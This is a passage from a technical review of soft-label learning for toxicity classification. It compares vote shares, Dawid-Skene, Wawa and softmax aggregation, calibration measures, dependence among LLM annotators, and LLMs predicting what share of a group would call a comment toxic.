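None of the four datasets in 2025 concerned toxicity. In the one closest in form, about five annotators labeled each social media reply as ironic or not. The best system reached a Manhattan distance of 0.42, which means its predictions differed from the observed share by 21 percentage points on average. Predicting the most common distribution from the training data for every reply gave an average error of 26 points. The top three systems in the overall ranking all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then computed the distribution from them. This suggests that the idea behind separate heads is sound, even though the heads did badly on HateXplain. The winning system used examples of each annotator's earlier labels, and adding demographic details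 made almost no difference.

Muhumuza and colleagues do not report any distance between their classifiers' outputs and the vote shares. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this distance for two other BERT classifiers on HateXplain, which also learn from the words that annotators highlighted. Soft labels brought one classifier closer to the vote shares, lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.180 to 0.118, while its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 68.7%. For the other, soft labels raised the divergence from 0.125 to 0.139 and left accuracy at 70.4%. Accuracy alone would not have shown how the fit changed in either case. On a set of Portuguese comments, soft labels again helped the first classifier and hurt the second. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed and softened the highlights together with the labels, so their results cannot isolate the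 effect of the labels.

Their soft-label classifier gave the post about refugees a 0.7 probability of being "offensive", though only one annotator in three had chosen that label. Even if the other 0.3 all went to "hate speech", the Manhattan distance between the prediction and the votes is 0.73. Giving the majority label a probability of 1 would have been closer, at 0.67.

### Closer on contested comments, further off on unanimous ones

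Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) make a more careful comparison in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They used three random seeds per classifier and scored texts that the annotators disagreed on separately from the rest. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments, which Bazaid and Zubiaga call contested.

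They trained two Arabic BERT-style language models with each of three methods: majority labels, vote shares and a separate head for each annotator. They tested both models on four test sets (one for each dialect and one that combined them), which gave each method eight trials. As in HateXplain, the choice of method made no clear difference to how well the classifiers predicted the majority label. On the separate dialects, the average Manhattan distance was 0.51 with majority labels, 0.49 with vote shares and 0.47 with separate heads. These distances correspond to average misses of about 25, 24 and 23.5 percentage points.

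The small average gain from training on vote shares combines two larger, opposite effects. Soft labels brought the outputs closer to the annotators' vote shares on contested comments in seven of the eight trials, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Soft labels pull a classifier's outputs away from 0 and 1, which can produce both effects. For example, if a classifier's output drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the Manhattan distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27 when two of three annotators called the comment sexist, but rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when all three did.

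A useful soft-label classifier would be less certain only about comments that divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested this by ranking comments by how close the predicted share was to 0.5, then calculating how often a random contested comment ranked above a random unanimous one. Guessing would give 50%. The soft-label classifiers scored 60% to 66%, and a simple baseline that uses only weighted word counts and was trained on majority labels scored 59% to 60%. The classifiers trained on majority labels usually scored slightly lower than the soft-label ones, by at most four points.

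The classifiers therefore learned a little from soft labels about which comments are contested, but not enough for a moderator to rely on them to pick comments for human review. Those that found many of the contested comments did so by flagging too many comments overall. The most extreme marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, when only 25% were.

### What three votes can measure

Part of the difficulty lies in the labels. With three votes and two classes, a vote share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Take again a comment that 30% of the population would call toxic, where the share from three random annotators has a standard error of 0.26. The four possible results have these probabilities:

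| Observed share | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 34% | 44% | 19% | 3% |

If the population splits 70/30 on whether a comment is objectionable, three annotators will still all agree 37% of the time, and the comment will count as unanimous. If only 5% of people object, three annotators will split 14% of the time, and the comment will count as contested. A classifier can't accurately predict "contested" and "unanimous" labels that depend this much on who happened to vote.

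Small samples also limit how good a distance score can get. A classifier that correctly predicted 0.30 for every comment with a true share of 0.30 would still average a Manhattan distance of 0.41 from the shares observed in three votes.

The Manhattan distance can give a wrong output a better score than the correct one. Suppose 10% of people would call a comment toxic. Most groups of three annotators will contain nobody who calls it toxic, so a classifier that outputs 0 gets an average distance of 0.20, while one that outputs the true 0.10 gets 0.29. KL divergence and cross-entropy do not have this flaw, because both are lowest on average when the output equals the true share. This is a reason to keep them when votes are few and the target is the population's view. Researchers who score soft-label classifiers by Manhattan distance on unanimous comments may be penalising some outputs that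 correctly estimate the wider public's view.

These calculations treat annotators as random draws from a population, which is roughly true of HateXplain, where different people labelled different posts. In the Arabic study, the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect, so a classifier could in principle learn their individual habits and predict their votes exactly. Those habits differed considerably, with one Moroccan annotator calling 33% of comments sexist and another 55%. However, when annotators saw a comment again, they repeated their label only 93% of the time. If these changes are independent across annotators, all three would repeat their labels on only about 81% of comments.

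HateXplain has 19,229 posts without the 919 that received three different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues trained their soft-label classifier on 15,383 posts, which is 80% of 19,229, so they apparently excluded the 919 posts that annotators disagreed on most. Although these posts have no majority label, they can be given a soft label of one third for each class.

### A better majority label or a better target

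Replacing one label per item with the vote shares of several annotators may correct the label itself, and it also adds information about disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these two effects using images of digits. They collected about six annotations per image and trained small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and soft labels from the same annotations.

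One set contained artificial digits that were meant to be ambiguous and that a model had originally labeled. The majority label from people differed from the model's label on about a third of them. The table shows the percentage-point gains in accuracy across three networks, with accuracy measured against the new majority labels.

| Images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
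|---|---|---|
| Annotators unanimous | 9.0 to 14.8 | 4.0 to 7.1 |
| Annotators divided | 0.7 to 4.4 | 4.4 to 6.3 |

Correcting the label produced most of the improvement where annotators agreed, but where they disagreed, the soft labels contributed at least as much as the correction and usually far more. On ordinary handwritten digits, whose original labels were already reliable, new majority labels raised or lowered accuracy by less than two points, and soft labels added one to five points.

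The fit to the annotators' distribution improved more clearly. For the strongest of the three networks, the KL divergence on ambiguous digits that divided annotators was 1.61 with the original labels, 0.91 with new majority labels and 0.48 with soft labels. More than half of that improvement came from correcting the labels. Without the comparison to new majority labels, all of it would have seemed to come from soft labels. On unanimous images, the same network did about equally well with majority and soft labels (0.27 and 0.26), whereas most of the Arabic classifiers did worse with soft labels on unanimous examples.

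In HateXplain, the majority label and the vote share come from the same three votes, so a corrected label cannot contribute to the difference between the first two classifiers. Any difference comes from training on the distribution itself, which had no effect on accuracy. Digits may suit soft labels better than posts do. People who confuse a 1 with a 7 are responding to a visible feature of the image, while the reason for a split vote on a post may lie with the annotators and leave no trace in the text. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold for language.

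### Predicting shares from annotators' backgrounds

If annotators disagree partly because of their backgrounds, a classifier may need to know those backgrounds. Parappan and Henao (2025), in *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, built a model that takes both a text and a description of the annotator. It first prompts an LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to name two values that people who consider the text safe might hold and two that people who consider it unsafe might hold. A second language model turns these four values into vectors, and the average of the vectors represents the text. The model adds a vector for the annotator's background, such as gender, race, age, education and location. A small neural network then estimates the probability that a person with this background would call the text unsafe. Repeating this for every annotator gives a predicted label distribution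 for the text.

Parappan and Henao tested the model on the two DICES datasets and on 4,500 social media posts with about 30 labels each. All three datasets have many more votes per text than HateXplain, so they provide a far better target. The table compares the model with one that sees only the text and one that has a head for each annotator, using the correlation between the predicted and observed shares of "unsafe" labels.

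| Model | DICES-990 | DICES-350 | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One head per annotator | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Values and backgrounds | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The gain is real, but the new model accounts for only about half of the variation between conversations in DICES-990 and about a quarter in the other two datasets, based on the squared correlations. The model also represents texts differently from the comparison models, so the gain may not come entirely from using annotators' backgrounds.

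The model's calibration was almost perfect by the paper's measure, which checks how often the observed share falls within a predicted range. For example, the model's 90% ranges contained the observed share about 90% of the time. Wide ranges can meet this standard as well as narrow ones, so a model can be almost perfectly calibrated and still have a correlation of 0.51.

The model always makes the same prediction for two people with the same recorded background, even if they vote differently. For individual votes in DICES-350, it ranked an "unsafe" label above a "safe" one only 65% of the time, no better than the best comparison model. Its advantage is in predicting vote shares for groups, and Parappan and Henao leave open whether that advantage would hold in a population with a different cultural mix from the people who supplied the training labels.

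## Turning votes into probabilities and checking them across 39 datasets

Most of the soft labels so far have been vote shares. Other aggregation rules turn the same votes into quite different probabilities.

Suppose four of five annotators label a chatbot reply "toxic" and one labels it "not toxic". The vote share for "toxic" is 0.80. Under the assumptions used earlier for the dark web reply (one correct label, equally common classes and independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time), a margin of three votes gives odds of 4³, or 64, to 1, so the probability that the reply is toxic is 64/65, or about 0.985. A soft label of 0.80 is therefore far too low on the one-truth reading, but it may be exactly right on the population reading, since one person in five may really consider the reply harmless.

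Softmax, another simple rule, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each class's vote count and divides each result by their sum. Here, the class with four votes gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95. Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, point out that a vote share gives zero probability to any class that nobody chose. Softmax always gives such a class a small probability.

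| Votes, toxic to not toxic | Vote share | Softmax | Probability if each annotator is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 12 to 8 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.985 |

With two classes, softmax and the calculation in the last column both depend only on the margin between the vote counts. They give the same answer when the calculation assumes annotators are right 73% of the time. The vote share doesn't reflect the size of the crowd, so it is 60% for both 12 to 8 and 3 to 2.

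The last column gives absurd results for large crowds that disagree. In DICES, 61 annotators called the lynching reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. With 80% accuracy, that margin of 26 votes would make the odds that the reply is unsafe 4²⁶ to 1, or about 4.5 quadrillion to 1. But if 96 annotators were each right 80% of the time and independent of each other, a vote this close would occur less than once in a thousand replies, so the vote is evidence against those assumptions.

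### Weighting annotators by how often they agree with the majority

Annotators are rarely equally reliable, so Wawa (Worker Agreement with Aggregate) weights each annotator's vote by how often they agree with the majority across the whole dataset. If the four annotators who chose "toxic" each agree with the majority 90% of the time and the dissenter 60%, the weighted share of votes for "toxic" is 3.6 / 4.2 = 0.86. ZeroBasedSkill, a similar method, fits the weights numerically and usually produces almost the same labels.

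However, Wawa still returns a weighted share of the votes. If five equally weighted annotators split four to one, it returns 0.80 for the majority label whether they are right 60% or 99% of the time. It also measures reliability against the majority vote, which puts outnumbered groups at a disadvantage, as in Liu and colleagues' test.

### Dawid-Skene

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a medical problem in which several doctors take a patient's history and record different answers, and nobody knows the true one. The method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together.

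It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which holds the probability of each label for each true class. With two classes, this comes down to how often the annotator calls a toxic text toxic and how often they call a harmless text toxic. If the matrices are known, Bayes' rule gives the soft label:

P(c | votes) ∝ π_c × θ₁(c, v₁) × θ₂(c, v₂) × … × θ_n(c, v_n)

Here π_c is the proportion of texts in class c, and θ_j(c, v_j) is the probability that annotator j chooses label v_j for a text of class c. Dividing by the total over all classes makes the probabilities add up to 1.

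Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which this overturns the majority. In terms of toxicity, 20% of texts are toxic, and three annotators vote as follows:

| Annotator | Vote | Probability of this vote if the text is toxic | Probability of this vote if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toxic | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Toxic | 0.65 | 0.30 |
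| 3 | Not toxic | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For "toxic" the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for "not toxic" it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of "toxic" is only 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it. The first two annotators often call harmless texts toxic, so their votes together multiply the odds of "toxic" by only about 4, while the third annotator's vote divides them by 8. The probability is also low because toxic texts are rare. If half of all texts were toxic, the same votes would give 0.34.

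In practice the matrices are unknown, so the method alternates between two steps. It starts with provisional soft labels, which can be the vote shares, and uses them to estimate each annotator's matrix, counting each text as partly toxic and partly not. Suppose an annotator labelled 100 texts whose probabilities of being toxic add up to 30, and the texts the annotator called toxic account for 24 of those 30. The annotator's estimated chance of recognising a toxic text is then 24/30, or 0.80. Next, the method uses the new matrices and the formula above to recalculate every text's soft label, and it repeats both steps until the results settle. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation, and Dawid and Skene describe it as slow but sure. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, from the software library that Wright and Augenstein used, stops after 100 rounds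 by default if the results have not settled earlier.

Dawid-Skene can learn more from a bad annotator than Wawa can. If an annotator always chooses the wrong label, Dawid-Skene can reverse their votes, which makes them as informative as someone who is always right. Wawa would give them a weight close to zero. Someone who calls 90% of texts toxic regardless of content has no effect on the Dawid-Skene result, because their vote is equally likely under both classes. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that Dawid-Skene can't tell which votes are right if too many annotators are adversarial.

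*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid-Skene with the majority vote in two cases. When a few experts work among many spammers, the spammers outvote the experts, but Dawid-Skene can identify the experts. When annotators are experts on only one type of item, the paper reports that Dawid-Skene gives those experts most of the weight and then mislabels the other type, while the majority vote still performs well. Toxicity data could easily contain the second case, for example if some annotators understand a dialect and others recognise tailored financial advice.

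The method also needs enough labels to estimate each annotator's matrix, which contains two unknown numbers when there are two classes and 90 when there are ten.

### What the independence assumption does to the result

The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if they err independently once the true label is fixed. Among toxic texts, the probability that one annotator errs must not depend on whether another does, and the same must hold among harmless texts. Annotators will usually still agree under this assumption, but only because they are responding to the same true label.

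If the assumption fails, the probability can be far too high. In the example with five annotators, suppose the four votes for "toxic" come from the same LLM under four names. Together they provide only as much evidence as one vote. That leaves one vote on each side, so the probability that the reply is toxic is 0.50, not 0.985. People's errors can also be dependent. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a corpus in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same hard ones.

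LLM annotators are likely to break the assumption because they share training data and ways of failing. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, therefore add a term for every pair of annotators. With v_j = 1 for a "toxic" vote and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of "toxic" become

b + Σ a_j v_j + Σ b_jk v_j v_k

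where the second sum runs over pairs. If two annotators tend to choose "toxic" together for reasons unrelated to the true label, the method can discount their agreement. When the dependence is the same for toxic and harmless texts, the pair terms cancel and leave a weighted vote with corrected weights. When it differs between the classes, agreement is evidence in itself. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every annotator's vote is individually no better than a coin toss, but annotators agree strongly with each other on texts of one class and not on those of the other. A method that assumes independence learns nothing from these votes however many annotators there are, while one that looks at agreement eventually makes almost no errors.

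They tested this on 4,000 comments from Jigsaw's data, using votes from six LLMs, including two Claude models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1. The correct label for a comment was "toxic" if at least half of its human annotators had said so.

| Rule for combining the six LLMs' votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 72% |
| Same dependence in both classes | 77% |
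| Different dependence in each class | 79% |

These rules estimated their weights without correct labels, so the ten-point gain over the majority vote required no additional annotation. Balasubramanian and colleagues deliberately made the sample difficult by drawing equal numbers of comments from each quarter of the vote-share range, so for half of the comments, between 25% and 75% of people had chosen "toxic". Replacing one or two annotators could have changed the "correct" label for a comment near the middle of that range.

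### Seven rules on the same toxicity labels

Researchers who want to train a classifier also need to know which rule produces the soft labels it learns most from. Wright and Augenstein compared seven rules on seven datasets covering four tasks: textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), part-of-speech tagging, toxicity detection and image classification. They always tested out of domain, with either different annotators or different texts or images from those used in training.

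For toxicity, the training and test texts came from the same source, but different annotators labeled them. The training labels came from annotator pools that Goyal and colleagues had selected by identity, and the test labels were the majority votes of the original Civil Comments crowd. Goyal and colleagues had drawn 30% of the dataset's 25,500 comments from those with a Perspective score above 0.6 and had asked for annotators aged 18 to 35. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20.

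The comparison included GLAD and MACE, which, like Dawid-Skene, estimate a hidden true label. GLAD also estimates how difficult each text is, and assumes that an annotator is more likely to be right if the annotator is more able or the text is easier. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or follows a fixed habit, such as always clicking the same answer, and estimates how often each annotator does one or the other. Wright and Augenstein also tested the plain average of all seven rules' soft labels. For the reply with four votes to one, averaging a vote share of 0.80, a softmax of 0.95 and a Dawid-Skene estimate of 0.985 would give 0.91.

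The first two columns of results compare each rule's soft labels with the original crowd's majority labels. The last two are for classifiers trained on the soft labels.

| Rule | Labels that match | Log loss of labels | Classifier's F1 | Classifier's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (hard label) | n/a | n/a | 68.3 | 0.459 |
| Vote share | 78.4% | 0.462 | 68.9 | 0.613 |
| Softmax | 78.4% | 0.826 | 68.3 | 0.448 |
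| Wawa | 78.5% | 0.460 | 67.8 | 0.548 |
| Dawid-Skene | 75.6% | 0.900 | 71.1 | 0.472 |
| GLAD | 77.7% | 0.940 | 60.6 | 0.468 |
| MACE | 78.1% | 0.988 | 64.0 | 0.467 |
| Average of seven rules | 78.4% | 0.487 | 68.1 | 0.440 |

Log loss is the cross-entropy against a hard label, and lower is better. Assigning every comment a probability of 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.693. Softmax, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE all did worse than that, because they gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 to many comments that the original crowd's majority labeled the other way. The vote share and Wawa gave far less extreme probabilities and did much better.

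On textual entailment, by contrast, where experts supplied the test labels, the vote share had the highest log loss of all the rules, at 0.355, compared with 0.323 for Dawid-Skene and 0.235 for GLAD. Pooling votes as evidence about a hidden true label worked well on this task, where people mostly agree about what counts as correct, but it produced overconfident labels on toxicity, where a second crowd supplied the test labels.

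The results for the trained classifiers are harder to explain. Dawid-Skene's labels matched the test labels least often, but the classifier trained on them had the highest F1. One possible reason is that Dawid-Skene marked more comments as toxic. This can lower accuracy but raise macro-F1, the score Wright and Augenstein report, because macro-F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight. GLAD and MACE had significantly lower F1 than every other method, and Wright and Augenstein advise against rules based on annotator skill or item difficulty for subjective tasks. They say Dawid-Skene is exempt because it makes no assumptions about skill, but this is doubtful, since the confusion matrix it estimates for each annotator is itself a measure of skill.

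No rule was best on every task. On entailment, the vote share gave the highest F1, 68.3 compared with 60.7 for majority labels, but with only 800 training examples, scores varied so much between runs that no difference was significant. On parts of speech, Dawid-Skene was best and the vote share was worst. On images, which had about 51 labels per training example, all the methods scored within half a point of each other. The average of the rules had the lowest classifier log loss on all three text tasks. It was also the only soft label that beat majority labels on log loss in all four tasks, though by just 0.001 on entailment. Wright and Augenstein rescaled the classifiers' outputs using half of the test set before calculating these losses, so the losses do not measure how trustworthy the raw probabilities were.

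In the 2025 results, majority labels and vote shares are less than one point apart, but an earlier version of the work, *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022), suggested that soft labels had a much larger benefit for toxicity. In that version, a classifier trained on the new pools' majority labels scored almost 20 F1 points lower than one trained on the original crowd's labels, and soft labels did much better than those majority labels. The test labels also came from the original crowd, so the 20-point gap measures the effect of changing annotators, not the gain from soft labels.

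The earlier version, from 2022, also combined the rules' outputs using the Jensen-Shannon centroid, the distribution with the smallest total Jensen-Shannon divergence from those outputs. The centroid was meant to be less affected than an average by a single outlying rule. It gave the most consistent classifiers in 2022, but its most probable labels matched the reference labels at exactly the same rate as the plain average's on all four tasks. The 2025 version uses only the average.

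### Measuring whether the probabilities are right

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested directly whether aggregation rules are calibrated, without training a classifier on the labels. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts texts into bins by the probability of the chosen label, called the confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, then averages the gaps, counting each bin by its number of texts:

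ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of texts in bin m and n is the total. Here is the calculation for five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with the vote share as the confidence:

| Vote | Share of texts | Confidence | Accuracy of the majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 80% | 98.5% | 18.5 points |
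| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 60% | 80.0% | 20.0 points |

The ECE is 12.8%. These annotators meet every assumption of the ideal case, and their majority vote is right 94% of the time, but the vote share is still well below the probability that the majority is right.

More annotators make this worse. With 1,000 of them, the vote share for the correct class would almost always be close to 0.80 and the majority would almost always be right, so the ECE would be about 20%. Singer and colleagues prove more generally that, as a crowd grows, a weighted vote share becomes calibrated only if the annotators' weighted average accuracy approaches 100%. They also prove that the full Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated for a crowd of any size if its model of the annotators is correct. So if Dawid-Skene is miscalibrated, its assumptions or its estimated confusion matrices must be wrong.

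People labelled the 39 datasets, which cover images, sentiment, language tasks and toxicity. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.0% for the vote share and 13.6% for Dawid-Skene. The vote share was generally underconfident, while Dawid-Skene was generally overconfident, as were GLAD and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on artificial data to combine votes.

More data improved Dawid-Skene's calibration but not the vote share's. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more labels per item, Dawid-Skene's ECE was 5.4%, while the vote share's was 12.3%. This fits the theory, since more labels allow better estimates of the confusion matrices but do not turn a share into a probability of being right. Meeting just one of the two conditions was not enough, as Dawid-Skene's ECE stayed at about 12% on the larger groups of datasets that did so.

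### The same test with LLM annotators

Singer and colleagues also compared people and LLMs on the same 800 sentence pairs from a textual entailment dataset. Each pair had ten human labels. The LLM crowd consisted of ten small open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families and one model from OpenAI.

| Annotators | ECE of vote share | ECE of Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.9% | 6.8% |
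| LLMs | 1.5% | 8.9% |

The LLMs' vote shares may have been calibrated because the models' errors happened to be dependent to about the right degree, so this result doesn't show that vote shares can be trusted as probabilities. If eleven annotators are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the vote share is underconfident by about 19 points. If they are copies of one model that is right 80% of the time, every vote is unanimous and the share is overconfident by 20 points. At some level of dependence in between, the two effects cancel out. With different models or questions, the vote shares might not be calibrated. For the study's other LLM crowd, which answered 265 multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge, the error appears to have been 9.2% for the vote share and 17.1% for Dawid-Skene.

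### Averaging the rules and rescaling the result

Because the vote share and Dawid-Skene err in opposite directions, Singer and colleagues propose averaging them before correcting the remaining error. To adjust a given rule's soft label, they average it with the vote share and the Dawid-Skene estimate. If the rule is the vote share, the vote share counts twice. For the reply with four votes to one, this gives (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.985) / 3 = 0.86.

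They then apply temperature scaling, a standard correction for classifiers. With two classes, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. A T below 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5, and a T above 1 moves them towards it. At T = 0.5, the odds of 6.2 to 1 become 39 to 1 and the soft label rises from 0.86 to 0.97. The researchers choose a single T for the whole dataset by minimising log loss on a set of items with clean labels.

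| Rule and datasets | ECE before | After rescaling only | After averaging and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, all 39 | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| Dawid-Skene, all 39 | 13.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| Vote share, 6 large with many labels per item | 12.3% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Dawid-Skene, 6 large with many labels per item | 5.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Averaging improves the vote share, but rescaling alone works better for Dawid-Skene. CrowdFM with rescaling alone had the lowest average error across all 39 datasets, at 4.3%.

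Unanimous votes may explain why rescaling improves the vote share so little. If all the annotators choose the wrong label, the correct one has a probability of 0, and rescaling can't change that at any temperature. Such cases dominate the log loss. Software that replaces 0 with a tiny positive number then fits a high temperature to reduce that loss, which pushes all the other probabilities too close to even. Rescaling worked much better with many labels per item, where unanimous errors should be rarer.

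The repair can also make calibration worse. On the entailment pairs labelled by LLMs, the vote share's ECE was about 2% before any repair. Rescaling alone raised it to 11.9%, and averaging and rescaling together raised it to 8.5%. The same problem with zeros may be responsible, because eleven related models will often be unanimously wrong. Researchers should therefore check whether a vote share needs repair before repairing it.

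Both the check and the repair require clean labels, which many annotation projects don't have. A team that has them can also use them earlier in the process, to measure each annotator's errors or to learn the annotators' weights directly. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses the same formula for Dawid-Skene and the ideal Bayesian rule, but for the Bayesian rule it counts each annotator's errors against true labels instead of estimating them from the votes.

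It is less clear what clean labels would be for toxicity. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that comparing probabilities with the majority's answer is theoretically unsound when people inherently disagree. Soft labels that exactly match how the population is split can look underconfident against majority labels, and rescaling would then push these correct shares towards 0 or 1.

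Wright and Augenstein avoid ECE on their toxicity data for this reason and instead measure how far each classifier's output is from the original crowd's vote share. Softmax, Dawid-Skene and MACE produced the highest number of near-perfect matches but also more large misses. The vote share, Wawa, ZeroBasedSkill and the average of the rules were closer on average. Rules that push labels towards 0 or 1 probably do well on comments where the crowd was unanimous and badly where it was divided. The classifier trained on the vote share had the worst log loss on this data, so its rank depends heavily on whether it is tested against a single majority label or the spread of opinion.

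### Asking annotators how sure they are

These rules use only the labels that annotators chose. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses each annotator's stated confidence. An annotator who is 70% sure of a label gives it 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 goes to their second choice or is spread evenly over the other classes. The text's soft label is the average over its annotators. If the four annotators who called the reply toxic were only 60% sure and the dissenter was certain, the soft label for "toxic" would be 0.48 instead of 0.80.

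People differ in how they use a confidence scale, so Wu and colleagues also adjusted each annotator's confidence according to how often others agreed with them. They tested the method on 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, with up to three annotators each, and on 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, which annotators had sorted into ten topics. The test sets contained only items that annotators were confident about and did not disagree on, so the results give little evidence of how well the method works on contested texts.

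| Training labels | F1, tweets | ECE, tweets | F1, articles | ECE, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Hard label, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| Soft label from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Soft label from confidence, adjusted for agreement | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

The adjusted labels for the tweets also use second choices, which on their own raised F1 from 73.7 to 74.5. Most of the F1 gain on the tweets came from using confidence to pick a better hard label, while keeping the label soft mainly improved calibration. Calibration alone is easy to improve, though. On the articles, spreading a fixed 10% of the hard label's probability evenly over the classes gave the same ECE of 0.096, but a lower F1 of 68.8.

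Dawid-Skene did slightly better than soft labels without confidence on the tweets, with an F1 of 71.7. Its F1 on the articles was only 19.6, because ten topics and one to six annotators per article left too few labels to estimate its many error rates. A stated confidence is informative even when a text has only one annotator, but it measures that person's doubt. Someone who is 70% sure that a reply is toxic has not estimated that 70% of people would agree.

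## Asking LLMs to predict how a group of people would judge a comment

Researchers can ask an annotator to predict what share of a group would call a comment toxic, instead of collecting votes. This is called perspective taking. An LLM can also make this prediction, and researchers can check it against what people actually say.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the strongest case for using LLMs this way. They argue that people and LLMs are both guessing when they predict a group's opinion, and that an LLM's guess is often more accurate when a project can afford only a few annotators per comment.

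### Votes and predictions on 120 comments

Amin and colleagues took their comments from Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. About 55 women and 54 men in the United States gave their own opinion of each of the 120 comments, on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". For each comment, the LLM must predict the share of women and the share of men who chose one of the two toxic levels. Amin and colleagues added non-binary people, but they found only 97 participants, so each comment received about 15 votes from this group.

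People who had not voted predicted these shares. Each comment had about eight predictions for women, eight for men and three or four for non-binary people. The LLMs received nearly the same instructions and answered with a percentage. Neither the people nor the LLMs saw the votes.

The shares the LLMs had to predict are themselves estimates. If half of a group would call a comment toxic, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 55 votes and 13 points with 15. The results for non-binary people are therefore less certain than the others.

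### The error of an average prediction

Amin and colleagues write each prediction as f + μ + r, where f is the true share, μ is the bias (the average error of predictions of this kind), and r is the difference between one prediction's error and that average. V is the variance of r, and γ is the correlation between the r values of any two predictions.

The average of k predictions misses the true share by μ + (r₁ + … + r_k)/k. The variance of the sum r₁ + … + r_k contains k terms of size V and k(k − 1) terms of size γV. Dividing by k² gives

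[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

and adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. If the correlation γ is 0.5, the average of three annotators has a variance of 0.5V + 0.5V/3, or 0.67V, the same as 1.5 independent annotators. In general, k annotators are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ.

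| Annotators | Worth at correlation 0.1 | Worth at correlation 0.5 | Worth at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding annotators never reduces the variance below what two independent annotators would give. The table covers only variance, and adding annotators does not reduce a bias that they all share.

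A randomly chosen group member's vote is an unbiased estimate of f, the fraction of the group that would call the comment toxic, but it can only be 0 or 1, so its variance is f(1 − f). If 30% of the group would call a comment toxic, one vote has an expected squared error of 0.21, and the average of five votes has 0.042. An LLM whose estimate is always off by 20 points has a squared error of 0.04, so it is about as accurate as five votes.

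### How many votes an LLM's estimate is worth

For women's judgments, Amin and colleagues found that one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's votes. On a comment with a true share of 30%, that corresponds to a typical error of 20 to 26 percentage points. An LLM can therefore match the handful of annotators that most datasets use, but not a crowd like the one in DICES.

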